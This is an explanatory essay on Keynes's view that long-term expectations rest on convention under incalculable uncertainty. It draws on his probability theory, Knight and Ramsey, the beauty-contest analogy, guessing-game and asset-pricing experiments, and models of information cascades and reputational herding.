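# Keynes on conventional judgment when the future is radically uncertain

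## What did Keynes mean by "we simply do not know"?

John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946) was an English economist whose work in the 1930s shaped modern macroeconomics, the study of output and employment across a whole economy. In that work, he held that for many decisions whose results lie years ahead, the evidence gives no basis for calculating a numerical probability. He called this state uncertainty, and he thought that people in it judge by convention, relying on shared working assumptions, chiefly that the existing state of affairs will continue.

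In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes asked why business investment fluctuates so much. His answer, in chapter 12, starts from the fact that a firm builds a railway or sinks a copper mine for what the project will earn over its whole life, so investment depends on what he called long-term expectation. The knowledge behind an estimate of earnings ten years ahead, he wrote, "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing". The following year, in *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) replied in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* to four critics of the book: Frank Taussig, Wassily Leontief, Dennis Robertson and Jacob Viner. After discussing their objections, he turned to where he thought he differed from earlier economists. They had accepted that the future might disappoint people, but had assumed that expectations at any given moment came in "a definite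 and calculable form", as if an actuary could price every risk.

### From roulette to the price of copper

Keynes explained what he meant by "uncertain" through examples of increasing uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, because people can work out the odds even though they don't know where the ball will land. Nor is the lottery that picks which Victory bonds, a British war loan, the government will repay next. Life expectancy is "only slightly uncertain", and the weather "only moderately" so. The cases he had in mind were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. About these, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever ..."

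For Keynes, uncertainty means having no sound way to say how unsure to be. The copper investor is uncertain in this sense, while the roulette player is only unsure what will happen. Uncertainty also comes in degrees, which is central to Dow's reading of Keynes in *Uncertainty* (2016). In her view, he took uncertain knowledge as the normal case, and the useful question is how much ground people have for their beliefs.

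In most of Keynes's examples, the possible outcomes are fairly clear, but their probabilities cannot be calculated. War breaks out or it does not, and copper will sell at some price. Later post-Keynesian economists, who treat incalculable uncertainty as the heart of Keynes's theory, went further. Some of them, including Paul Davidson and G. L. S. Shackle, developed versions of what the school now calls fundamental uncertainty, in which nobody can even list the possible outcomes in advance. An article in Prospect (2018) credits Keynes himself with something close to this stronger idea. His invention example gives that reading some support, since whatever makes an invention obsolete may be something nobody has yet thought of. But his sentence about "calculable probability" makes only the weaker claim that the probabilities cannot be calculated, which he had spent years defending.

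### Probabilities without numbers

The defence is in a book that began as Keynes's fellowship dissertation at Cambridge, long before he wrote about slumps. The dissertation failed at the first attempt. According to MacTutor's *Keynes*, he revised it, won the fellowship in March 1909, and put off publication while he worked at the Treasury during the First World War.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) treats probability as a relation between evidence, *h*, and a conclusion, *a*. If knowing *h* justifies believing *a* to degree α, then the probability of *a* given *h* is α, which he wrote as *a/h* = α. A statement is probable only relative to some evidence, just as a town is three miles away only relative to some other place. The relation is nonetheless objective, in that how far the given evidence supports the conclusion does not depend on anyone's opinion.

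A probability of this kind need not have a numerical value. It has one only in a special type of case, typically where the evidence divides the possibilities into equally probable alternatives, as with the faces of a die. In other cases people can rank probabilities without measuring them. Certain peculiar marks on a painting make it more probable that a particular artist painted it, but nobody can say that they make it twice as probable. Sometimes people cannot even rank the probabilities. Suppose three sets of experiments each support a different generalisation. The first set is the largest, the second varies the conditions most carefully, and the third supports the broadest claim. Keynes thought there was "surely, no answer" to the question of which generalisation is most probable.

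Keynes compared probability to similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco than one in blue calf, and it is also more like one in red calf than one in blue calf. The blue morocco shares its leather and the red calf shares its colour, but there may be no fact about which counts for more. Similarly, he thought, probabilities lie on several paths between impossibility and certainty, and only those on the same path can be compared. He applied this to deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high and the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. He thought it rational in that case to let caprice decide and waste no time on the debate.

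One objection Keynes considered was that every probability must have a figure, because insurers at Lloyd's of London will quote a rate on practically anything. He looked at the rates Lloyd's quoted in August 1912 for insurance against three candidates winning the American presidency, which were 60 per cent for Woodrow Wilson, 30 per cent for William Howard Taft and 20 per cent for Theodore Roosevelt. These add up to 110 per cent, so a broker who sold all three policies in equal amounts was sure of a 10 per cent profit whoever won, and needed no opinion about the election. A quote shows that the insurer thinks the premium exceeds the risk, but not that the risk has a definite size.

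The other objection came from followers of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that the number always exists, even when people don't know it. Keynes replied that they were confusing getting a new probability with discovering an existing one. A traveller who learns the statistics of railway accidents gets a new probability, relative to new evidence, which is a figure her old evidence did not contain.

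In this context, "we simply do not know" means that we cannot put a number on the probability of some events, though we may still be able to compare how likely they are. A Londoner in 1937 could reasonably have thought a European war more likely after a new round of rearmament than before it, without being able to give a numerical probability at either time.

### How much evidence, and why ignorance is not even odds

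Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from what he called the weight of the argument, meaning the amount of relevant evidence behind it. If one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds an unknown mixture in which each ball is as likely to be black as white, the chance of drawing white is one half from either urn, but the judgment about the known urn has more weight. New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. More evidence doesn't necessarily narrow a forecast. Someone who knows that a quantity could be anything from 5 to 9, and then learns that it must be 5, 8 or 9, has more evidence, but her forecast may have a wider spread.

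In 1921 Keynes doubted that the idea of weight had much practical use, partly because he could find no rule for when to stop gathering evidence, but by 1936 he had found a use for it. He wrote in chapter 12 that it would be foolish to attach great weight to matters that are "very uncertain". In a footnote he explained that "very uncertain" does not mean "improbable" and referred readers to his old chapter on weight. The same passage introduces the state of confidence, which is how likely people think it is that their best forecast will turn out quite wrong. *Whither Keynesian probability* (Zappia, 2016) records that in 1938 Keynes still connected weight with the extra return that people demand before they part with cash.

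"Uncertainty" can therefore mean two things. A judgment may have a numerical probability but little weight of evidence behind it, as with the unknown urn, or it may have no numerical probability at all. Chapter 12 draws on both ideas, while the famous 1937 passage is about the second.

There is an obvious way to supply one. If people know nothing that favours one possibility over another, why not give each the same chance? Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference, and he attacked it with an example that he took from the German writer Johannes von Kries. Suppose that a substance's volume per unit of mass, *v*, lies somewhere between 1 and 3, and that nothing more is known. Equal odds over volume give

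P(*v* between 1 and 1.5) = 0.5 ÷ 2 = 1/4.

But density, *d*, is simply 1/*v*, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. The same ignorance licenses equal odds over density. A volume between 1 and 1.5 corresponds to a density between 2/3 and 1, which gives

P(*d* between 2/3 and 1) = (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2.

The substances are the same under both descriptions, but the chance has doubled. Other ways of measuring the same quantity would give still other answers.

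The same arithmetic applies to one of the 1937 examples. Suppose an investor knows only that a new machine will become obsolete in somewhere between 10 and 30 years. Equal odds over years put the chance of losing it within 15 years at 1/4. Equal odds over the yearly rate of write-off, which is one divided by the machine's life, put it at 1/2. An investor who "just assumes equal chances" has therefore made an unstated choice of units that she cannot justify from the evidence. Keynes kept the principle, subject to conditions, for cases such as dice, where the problem itself supplies the alternatives. But he did not accept it as a solution for the long-range investor, and he repeated in 1936 that equal probabilities drawn from a state of ignorance lead "to absurdities".

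### Knight's distinction

The American economist Frank Knight also wrote on the subject in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he distinguished three situations. With a perfect die, a person can calculate the chances from general principles. With house fires she cannot, but she can count past fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory can do neither, because too few past decisions are similar enough to be a useful guide, so he has to make an estimate. Knight used "risk" only for the first two situations, where people can measure the chances, and "uncertainty" for the third. Economists now often use "Knightian uncertainty" for any situation with unknown odds.

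Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty to explain profit. If a champagne maker knows that a steady share of bottles will burst, the breakage is a predictable cost that the price covers. Insurance likewise turns the risk of fire into a regular cost. Competition should eliminate any gain from hazards that firms can pool, so lasting profit must come from those they cannot.

Knight and Keynes both thought that most business decisions rest on no real calculation, and both recognised degrees of uncertainty between the extremes. Knight also distinguished a forecast from a person's confidence in it, and thought that action depends as much on the confidence as on the forecast. This idea is close to Keynes's "state of confidence".

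Keynes and Knight disagreed about what people do when probabilities cannot be measured. Knight insisted that they form a probability anyway. He wrote that the businessman expresses his opinion as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feels about it as he would about any other odds. Knight thought that in a single isolated decision, whether the odds are measurable makes no difference to the businessman's conduct. He even offered "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names for risk and uncertainty. He was also more willing than Keynes to accept even odds, since he thought a probability judgment based on mere ignorance may settle how to act if a person has nothing better. Keynes denied that the fraction always exists, and he thought its absence changes conduct a great deal, because it is one reason people hold cash that earns nothing.

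Keynes and Knight also disagreed about what a probability is. Knight thought the chance of rolling a six is "really" one in six, because nothing in the world favours any face, while Keynes thought it is one in six relative to what a person knows. Packard, Bylund and Clark (2021), in *Keynes and Knight on uncertainty*, trace the two theories to opposed philosophical assumptions and conclude that they differ much more than economists had supposed. Knight's text supports them on the point that matters most here, since his entrepreneur has a personal probability for everything. This puts Knight closer to Keynes's sharpest critic than to Keynes.

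### Ramsey's bets and Keynes's concession

That critic was Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930 at the age of 26. He first objected to Keynes's claim that people perceive relations of probability between evidence and conclusions. "I do not perceive them", Ramsey wrote, and he suspected that nobody else did either (quoted in Davis, 1997, *J. M. Keynes on History and Convention*).

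Ramsey's alternative was to measure degrees of belief by how people will bet. Suppose a slip pays £1 if war breaks out by a certain date. If someone would as soon sell the slip as buy it at 30 pence, her degree of belief in war by that date is 0.3. Her prices must also be consistent. Someone who values both the war slip and a matching "no war" slip at 60 pence will pay £1.20 for a certain £1. Ramsey argued that a person avoids such guaranteed losses only if her degrees of belief obey the ordinary laws of probability. On this view, an investor who can choose between bets on the copper price of 1957 has a probability even for that.

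The American statistician Leonard Savage built this into a general theory in 1954. He started with a person's preferences between actions and assumed no probabilities. He supposed that she can rank any two actions, that her rankings are consistent, and that she compares two actions without regard to circumstances in which both turn out the same. With a few more similar conditions, he proved that she chooses as if she had one definite probability for every event and were maximising her expected benefit. This became the standard theory of choice in economics, and it has no separate category for events without probabilities.

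Savage's theorem rests on the assumption that a person can rank every pair of actions, which Keynes would have rejected. A cautious person might buy the war slip at 20 pence, sell it at 50, and refuse to deal at any price in between. Her bets then reveal a range, and she need not pick a single number within it. The betting method also finds the number that a person's choices express, whereas Keynes wanted to know whether the evidence supports that number. Two investors with the same facts may bet at 0.1 and at 0.7, and both can be consistent. Still, Ramsey had found a real weakness in Keynes's account. If nobody can perceive the relations that Keynes described, it is hard to see how anyone could tell which investor is being reasonable.

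Reviewing Ramsey's posthumous papers in 1931, Keynes conceded that people's basic degrees of belief are part of their human equipment, more like memory than formal logic, and added, "I think he is right". But he also said that Ramsey had not quite succeeded in distinguishing rational degrees of belief from belief in general. Scholars have argued ever since about how much Keynes conceded. Bradley Bateman thinks Keynes adopted Ramsey's subjective theory, but Jochen Runde disputes this reading. Davis thinks Keynes changed his view deeply, giving up the idea that individuals intuit probabilities and coming to believe that people form judgments by watching one another. Yet Davis accepts Runde's point that Keynes almost certainly still saw probability as mainly a matter of ranking.

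The best evidence that Keynes kept his theory of probability comes from letters that Zappia examines. In July 1938, Keynes wrote to Hugh Townshend, a civil servant and former pupil, that "on my theory of probability" the probabilities themselves "are not numerical". He added that there remain "millions of cases" in which a person cannot even arrange an order of preference. This directly contradicts Savage's later assumption that people can rank all their options. Keynes wrote it seven years after his supposed surrender to Ramsey, and he would have had no reason to do so if he had adopted Ramsey's view. He does seem to have lost his old explanation of how a person recognises a reasonable belief, and Davis argues that convention took its place.

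## How do people judge when they cannot calculate?

Keynes introduced convention in chapter 12 to explain how investors value shares. In earlier times, an owner who built a factory was usually stuck with it, so he had little reason to keep asking what it was worth. A stock exchange reprices many businesses every day. Keynes compared the shareholder to a farmer who taps his barometer after breakfast, takes his capital out of farming between ten and eleven, and wonders later in the week whether to put it back. Share prices also affect what firms build, because it makes no sense to start a business when a similar one can be bought for less. But if hardly anyone can tell what a business will earn in ten years, investors need some way to value it other than forecasting its earnings.

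### The convention of chapter 12

Keynes thought that people tacitly agree to assume the existing state of affairs will continue indefinitely, except where they have specific reasons to expect a change. In a market, they treat the current price as the one correct price given what people now know, and expect it to move only as far as new facts justify. Keynes denied that any price could be correct in this sense, because people know too little to determine one.

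Keynes also insisted that following the convention "does not mean that we really believe" it. Investors know from long experience that things will change, and that the results of a long investment seldom match the first estimate. They use the convention to decide how to act. An investor may be sure that the copper industry will look quite different in twenty years and still value a mine at today's copper price, because she doesn't know which other price to use.

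Decisions also depend on the state of confidence, which is how likely people think their best forecast is to be badly wrong. Someone who expects large changes but has little idea what form they will take will have weak confidence in her forecast. Two investors can therefore expect the same earnings from a mine and make different decisions, because one has much less confidence in the forecast.

### The three techniques of 1937

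In the *Quarterly Journal* article, Keynes listed three techniques that let people act under uncertainty and still look like "rational, economic men":

1. They treat the present as a much better guide to the future than past experience would justify, and largely ignore changes whose character they know nothing about.
2. They assume that current prices, and the kinds of goods that firms now produce, sum up future prospects correctly until something new and relevant turns up.
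3. They know that their own judgment is worthless, so they fall back on the judgment of the rest of the world, which may be better informed, and try to conform with the majority or the average.

When each person is trying to copy the others, the result is what he called a conventional judgment.

The first two techniques restate the convention described in chapter 12, and the third is largely new. In the book, the crowd matters mostly because professional investors try to guess what it will do next, whereas in the article, ordinary people follow the crowd because it might know something they don't. But if ten merchants each value a mine by asking the other nine, they may agree on a figure that isn't based on any knowledge of the mine.

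Davis defines Keynes's convention as a temporarily settled state of opinion that comes from many people's interdependent judgments. This definition fits the third technique well but the first less well, because a person could assume that next year will be like this year without consulting anybody.

### A forecast that people resisted

Both texts present convention as a substitute for missing knowledge. In *Some economic consequences of a declining population*, his Galton Lecture to the Eugenics Society the same month, Keynes (1937) made the bolder claim that the convention influences people even when they have good reason to expect a definite change. His example was population. Births and deaths take a long but definite time to have their effects, so people could already see that Britain's steep population growth would soon give way to a stationary or falling population. Here, he said, "we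 in fact have a considerable power of seeing into the future", yet most people showed "a great resistance to acting on it in practice".

Keynes gave rough figures to explain why he thought ignoring the end of population growth would be harmful. At full employment, Britain would save between 8 and 15 per cent of its income each year. Its capital was worth about four years' income, so these savings would increase it by 2 to 4 per cent a year. In the past, about half of the growth in capital had served a growing population, and most of the rest had supported a rising standard of living, which seldom improved by more than 1 per cent a year. With a stationary population, even the lowest rate of saving would supply about twice as much new capital as better living standards required. Unless people consumed more or interest rates fell, the result would be unemployment. Businesses were unlikely to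 prepare for this, because they judged by present demand much more than by future demand.

The convention in chapter 12 allows an exception when people have specific reasons to expect a change. If the lecture is right, people often fail to apply this exception. But Keynes gave little evidence of this, and people's behaviour at the time only partly fits his claim. As The Spectator reported that week in *Population and Prosperity* (1937), even the man in the street had some idea of the population trend, and the usual response was to want to stop it. Hitler and Mussolini were already acting on the forecast, but by trying to raise the number of births rather than by preparing for a smaller population as Keynes wanted.

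The forecast was also wrong, or at least very early. Births jumped in the baby boom after the Second World War, and the Financial Times, in *The costs of a declining population* (2020), judged that Keynes had worried a couple of generations too soon. The time lag he relied on lets us predict how many people already born will reach adulthood, but the future population also depends on how many children they will have. A manufacturer who ignored the lecture and assumed continued growth would have been right about the population. Keynes chose this example to show that people can sometimes see ahead, but it better supports his usual view that they can't.

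### Why the convention steadies affairs

Keynes argued that investors who can rely on the convention find investment reasonably safe over a short period, and so over any number of short periods in a row. Suppose an investor buys shares in a copper mine. She has no idea what the mine will be worth in ten years, but if everyone else values it by present conditions, only news can change the price much, and she can sell before a great deal has happened. She therefore only has to judge whether bad news is likely in the next few months, and she can judge again when those months are over.

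This safety exists only for individuals, because each shareholder in a mine can sell, but somebody must always own the mine, and the community can't turn it back into money. Still, Keynes thought it was useful for people to believe they could sell easily, because it made them willing to take risks. He considered making the purchase of an investment permanent, "like marriage", so that investors would have to think about its long-term prospects. But many of them might then keep their savings in cash or lend them out, and fewer new projects would be funded.

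### Why it breaks

Keynes gave several reasons why the convention is precarious. By the 1930s, many shareholders had never managed the businesses they owned and knew little about them, so less real knowledge went into share prices. Investors also overreacted to temporary profits. He had heard that shares in American ice companies sold for more in summer, when profits were high, than in winter. He thought a bank holiday could raise the market value of the British railways by several million pounds.

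The opinions behind a conventional price also have no "strong roots of conviction", so they can change violently because of something that hardly affects what a business will earn. This is most likely in abnormal times, when people doubt that things will go on as they are but have no definite alternative in mind. Keynes thought the resulting waves of optimism and pessimism were unreasoning, yet "in a sense legitimate", because there was no solid basis for a calculation.

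Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky wrote in *Keynes in the Long Run* (2007) that these conventions can inspire confidence for long periods but are "too flimsy to withstand shocks". Keynes himself made the stronger claim that a convention could collapse without any large shock. His account also suggests why the collapse is sudden. The mine's shareholder felt safe because she expected others to keep valuing the mine in the usual way. Once she doubts this, she has no view of its long-term value to fall back on, so it is sensible to sell before they do. Her sale then gives them a reason for the same doubt.

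Lenders can also bring share prices down, because many investors buy with borrowed money. Keynes noted that prices can collapse if either investors lose confidence or banks lose confidence in the investors, but a recovery requires both to regain confidence.

### Guessing what the crowd will do

Keynes thought that professional investors, although they know more than the public, mostly use their skill to predict how the public will value an asset a few months later rather than to correct these mistakes. He called such prediction "speculation" and used "enterprise" for forecasting what assets will earn over their whole lives.

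Keynes gave an example to show that speculation can be sensible. An investor believes that an asset is worth 30 to someone who keeps it, and its price is 25. She also expects the market to price it at 20 in three months. If she buys now, she expects to be down 5 by then, which is a fifth of her money. If she waits and buys at 20, she stands to gain 10 instead of 5. She does better by waiting even if she is right that the asset is worth 30. If other investors who value it at 30 also wait, there will be fewer buyers at 25, which helps cause the fall they expect.

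Keynes accepted that some patient investors try to profit from everyone else's short-sightedness, and that it makes "a vast difference" to a market whether they predominate. But he thought they had the harder job, because they need large reserves to survive a fall in prices, they can't safely borrow much, and the committees that employ them tend to think them rash. He believed speculation was much stronger in New York than in London, where high fees and a transfer tax discouraged frequent trading, and he suggested a similar tax for the United States.

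Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers had to choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the entrant whose choice was closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. It is therefore better to choose the faces that most people find prettiest than the ones you prefer, but the other entrants will have thought of that too. So you try to work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes called this the third degree, and he believed that some people practised "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees".

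In the 1937 article, people copy the majority because they hope it is better informed. A contestant, by contrast, may think the other entrants have terrible taste and still try to match them, because their choices decide who wins.

### How many steps ahead do people think?

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) tested this kind of reasoning in a number game. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average won 20 German marks, then about $13. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If they have all worked that out, the best choice is 22, and one more step gives 15. The steps continue down to 0, the only number everyone can choose without anyone wishing to change.

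Four of the groups, with 67 people, played this version. Their average choice in the first round was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth were at the third step or beyond. Given what people chose, the best choice was about 25, so those who reasoned two steps ahead did well, and a perfect logician who chose 0 would have lost. The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Their median choices were between 28 and 35 in the first round and between 3 and 10 in the last, but Nagel found no general increase in how many steps ahead people reasoned. They mostly started from the latest average and again reasoned about two steps from there.

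Newspaper readers behaved similarly, although they had a week or more to think and could win larger prizes. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business paper *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, which together attracted about 7,900 entries. The averages were 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08, and the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7. The most popular choices were around 33, around 22, and the lowest numbers allowed. Fifty *Spektrum* entrants explained in their comments that the logic leads to 0, but 29 of them still chose a higher number, and many of those 29 expected other people not to reason that far.

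These results support Keynes's claim about degrees of guessing. If choosing your own favourite face is like choosing a number without thinking about the other players, his third degree corresponds to two steps of reasoning, which lead to a choice of about 22. Many people reason that far, but few stop at any of the next several steps.

But the experiments don't test whether a conventional price is arbitrary. Aiming for two-thirds of the average leads careful reasoners towards 0, whereas entrants in Keynes's competition had to match the average. A number game with that rule is closer to Keynes's stock market, where a price can persist because people expect it to. In such a game, everyone choosing 40 is as stable as everyone choosing 70 and, as Nagel points out, an experimenter can't tell from people's choices how many steps of reasoning they took.

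### Prices that depend on forecasts

Laboratory markets come closer to testing that part of the account. In *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005) had groups of six people repeatedly predict the price of an asset, which a computer then set using their predictions. The participants knew the past prices and their own past predictions, but not the equations behind the market. Prices differed significantly from the asset's fundamental value, the value its future income would justify, and typically moved up and down around it or approached it slowly. Hommes and colleagues found that the participants in each group came to use a common prediction strategy.

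The equation for a 2008 experiment of this kind, which *Machine Spirits* (2026) sets out, shows how a shared opinion can keep itself going. Six people made forecasts over 50 periods without communicating, and the price in each period was

price = (average forecast of the next price + average dividend) ÷ (1 + interest rate).

Suppose the dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The fundamental value is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 ÷ 1.05 = 60. But if everyone forecasts 80, the price is 83 ÷ 1.05, or about 79. Their forecast is a third above the fundamental value, yet the price almost matches what they forecast, so they have little reason to change their minds. Crop markets can work the other way, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, which pushes the price down.

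The 2005 results support Keynes's claim that people can settle on a shared valuation that the asset's income doesn't justify. They also suggest that this can happen without uncertainty in his sense, since the experimenters' asset had a definite fundamental value and prices still departed from it. The participants didn't need to copy one another directly, because they could all respond to the same past prices.

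Keynes's complaint about short horizons also has some experimental support. Evans and co-authors (2022) found that prices in a laboratory market were less volatile, and closer to fundamental value, when people had to forecast further ahead. Keynes suggested making investments permanent, like marriage, because he hoped long-term owners would study an asset's real prospects. Evans and co-authors instead argue that people in their experiment disagreed more about the distant future, which kept them from settling on the same wrong price.

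### Investment, money and animal spirits

When a convention breaks, people want to hold money. Keynes called this desire "a barometer of the degree of our distrust of our own calculations and conventions". In a crisis there is little extra cash, so not everyone can hold more of it. Share and bond prices fall until enough owners stop trying to sell, and as bond prices fall, interest rates rise.

This reduces investment, because firms won't build new factories when they can buy existing ones for less. Pessimism about future profits also reduces investment, and the two tend to come together, since whatever makes people pessimistic about profits usually makes them want more cash as well. Keynes saw only one way the process might correct itself. If output falls far enough, everyday business needs less money, and the money released may eventually lower interest rates. He expected this to come late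 and to have an uncertain effect.

Even when share prices are calm, somebody has to decide to build a factory. Keynes thought that most such decisions come from animal spirits, "a spontaneous urge to action rather than inaction", and that a new business relies on exact calculation only a little more than an expedition to the South Pole does. The founder puts aside the thought of failure "as a healthy man puts aside the expectation of death". If that optimism fades, calculation can't replace it, and investment falls. He thought this was why fear of a Labour government or of Roosevelt's New Deal could depress business even if nobody had worked out what either would cost. The experiments on guessing and forecasting don't test this part of his account, because their participants never had to decide whether to start anything.

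Keynes wrote that long-term expectation "is often steady" and that other factors help to compensate when it is not, so he warned against concluding that "everything depends on waves of irrational psychology". For many investments, the distant future matters little, because £100 due in thirty years is worth only about £23 today at 5 per cent interest, and the asset may be obsolete by then. Owners of buildings can pass much of the risk to tenants through long leases, and monopoly utilities can charge prices that practically guarantee part of their income. Public authorities may build for the social benefit without needing to know the financial return. Keynes therefore expected the rate of interest to have a great, though not decisive, influence on investment in normal circumstances.

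## Is it reasonable to follow a convention?

Keynes wrote much more about how people fall back on convention than about whether they are right to do so. Economists have since offered several reasons for following one. Some of these reasons hold only if the future is less uncertain than Keynes believed. Others are good reasons for one person, but acting on them makes the group worse at judging.

### Saving effort and trusting experience

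The simplest reason to follow a convention is that it saves effort. Keynes accepted this reason for decisions whose results arrive quickly. Arena and Nasica (2021) point out in *Keynes's methodology and the analysis of economic agent behavior* that he thought it would waste a firm's time to work out its expectations afresh each time it started production, because most circumstances stay the same from one day to the next. A baker who makes yesterday's number of loaves will know by evening if she was wrong, but the owner of a copper mine may not know for ten years. If no calculation can settle what the mine will earn, the owner has a good reason to stop calculating, but that doesn't give her a reason to trust the conventional answer.

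The economists Rod O'Donnell and Gay Meeks have defended convention as ordinary induction. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, and they seem to reason the same way when they assume that present conditions will last unless there is a specific reason to expect a change. But Keynes complained in 1937 that people trust the present more than "a candid examination of past experience" would justify. An investor who studied a century of copper prices would probably learn that prices twenty years apart are often very different. Reasoning by induction, she might still start from today's price, but she would have little confidence in it.

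O'Donnell uses the term "weak rationality" for relying on experience, common sense and other people's opinions when reason can't give a definite answer, and he thinks it is wrong to call this irrational. Anna Carabelli and Nicolò De Vecchi, whose view Arena and Nasica report, are stricter. They think Keynes accepted convention only in cases of total ignorance, and that someone who knows even a little about the mine should use that knowledge to form her own judgment.

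### Others may know more

Keynes thought people copy others because the rest of the world may be better informed. The French economists André Orléan and Jean-Pierre Dupuy have developed this argument. Suppose an investor who knows nothing about a mine copies another person's valuation. She gains if that person knows something about the mine and loses nothing if he doesn't. But he may be copying too, so the argument only works if somebody has looked at the mine.

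Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who have some evidence of their own and also watch one another. Suppose investors choose in turn between two mines, only one of which is any good. Each investor sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and each one's private evidence points to the good mine two times in three. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own. (The original model has her toss a coin, but Welch (2023), in *IC*, teaches it with this simpler rule.)

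The first investor follows her evidence. The second chooses the same mine if his evidence also favours it. If his evidence favours the other mine, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he follows his own. Later investors can therefore infer his evidence from his choice. If the first two choose the same mine, the third investor knows that two pieces of evidence favour it. She copies them even if her own evidence favours the other mine, because the balance is still two to one. The fourth investor therefore learns nothing from her choice and copies for the same reason, as does everyone after him. If the first two choose different mines, their evidence cancels out and the third investor is in the same position as the first.

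The chance that the first two are both right is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the chance that they are both wrong is 1/9. Otherwise the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the good mine is therefore

(4/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5.

The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) gives the same figure for a classroom version with marbles. With the coin toss, the crowd is wrong 2 times in 7 instead of 1 in 5. So copying is reasonable for each investor, who would be wrong 1 time in 3 on her own. But the thousandth follower is no more likely to be right than the third, because nobody's evidence has affected the choices since the copying began. If the investors could see one another's evidence, the majority of a hundred would almost always be right.

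The model also explains sudden reversals. However large the crowd becomes, it rests on a lead of only two pieces of evidence. If a newspaper prints an unfavourable report on the popular mine, and the report is as reliable as one investor's evidence, the lead falls to one. The next investor whose own evidence is unfavourable will then stop copying. The possibility that the better option has changed can also cause reversals. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives an example in which the better option changes only 5 per cent of the time, but the crowd changes its choice more than 9 per cent of the time. So the violent changes that Keynes blamed on weak convictions can also happen among people who calculate perfectly.

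There is some evidence that people copy in this way. The survey cites a study of patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes instead of their own information.

But the investors in the model know exactly how reliable everyone's evidence is, and under the uncertainty Keynes described they would not. Keynes also imagined people who think their own judgment is worthless. If they are all correct, each person's evidence is right half the time, and so is the crowd. If the evidence is right 55 per cent of the time, the crowd is right about 60 per cent of the time. Copying the crowd therefore helps little when everyone's evidence is weak, which is when Keynes expected people to rely on it most.

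A crowd does better when some of its members ignore what the others do. The survey notes that overconfident people can help everyone who chooses after them, because their choices still reveal their own evidence. It also mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior so that the younger judges couldn't simply follow the older ones.

### When agreement is its own reward

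Sometimes a common opinion is worth following because people's belief in it makes it true. In the forecasting experiments, a price well above an asset's fundamental value could persist because everyone expected it to. Keynes similarly thought that a long-term interest rate could last if people were sufficiently convinced that it would. This is a good reason for someone who plans to sell next month to go along with the market's opinion, but a poor one for the owner who keeps the mine, because the amount of copper in the ground doesn't depend on what investors think.

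Tony Lawson, a Cambridge economist, has argued that following conventions also protects people's positions relative to others. Keynes noticed something similar in workers, who more strongly resist a wage cut that affects only them than a rise in prices that makes everyone poorer. A fund that holds the same shares as its rivals can lose half its value without falling behind them. Holding those shares makes sense for a manager whose clients compare funds, but it doesn't help a pensioner who needs the money.

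Following the convention is also a way to avoid blame. In explaining why long-term investors are so often criticised, Keynes wrote that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Voss (2016) recounts in *How should the Post Keynesian School define "Uncertainty"?* that Keynes thought if such an investor succeeded, people would only become more convinced that he was rash, and if he failed in the short run, which was very likely, they would show him little mercy.

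David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein turned this into a model in 1990. Some managers are able and others are not, but nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Able managers receive real information about an investment, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, while the others receive only noise. Employers therefore treat agreement between managers as a sign of ability. A manager who moves second may ignore his own information and copy the first, because if both are wrong, his employer can attribute the mistake to bad luck. People in the copying model follow others in order to be right, but this manager may copy a decision he would reject if the money were his own.

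In 2000, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found evidence of this kind of pressure among American stock analysts. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. This suggests that conformity is prudent for people who have not yet established a reputation, but it also makes the consensus less useful to everyone else, because analysts who agree for fear of standing out provide much less evidence than analysts who agree after separate investigations.

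### A comforting irrationality?

Ted Winslow argues that Keynes saw following convention as an irrational way of coping with uncertainty, which comforts people by hiding how little they know. He rejects attempts to find good reasons for it in Keynes's work. Parts of Keynes's 1937 article support Winslow's reading. In it, Keynes mocked the "pretty, polite techniques, made for a well-panelled Board Room", and accused classical economics of being one of them.

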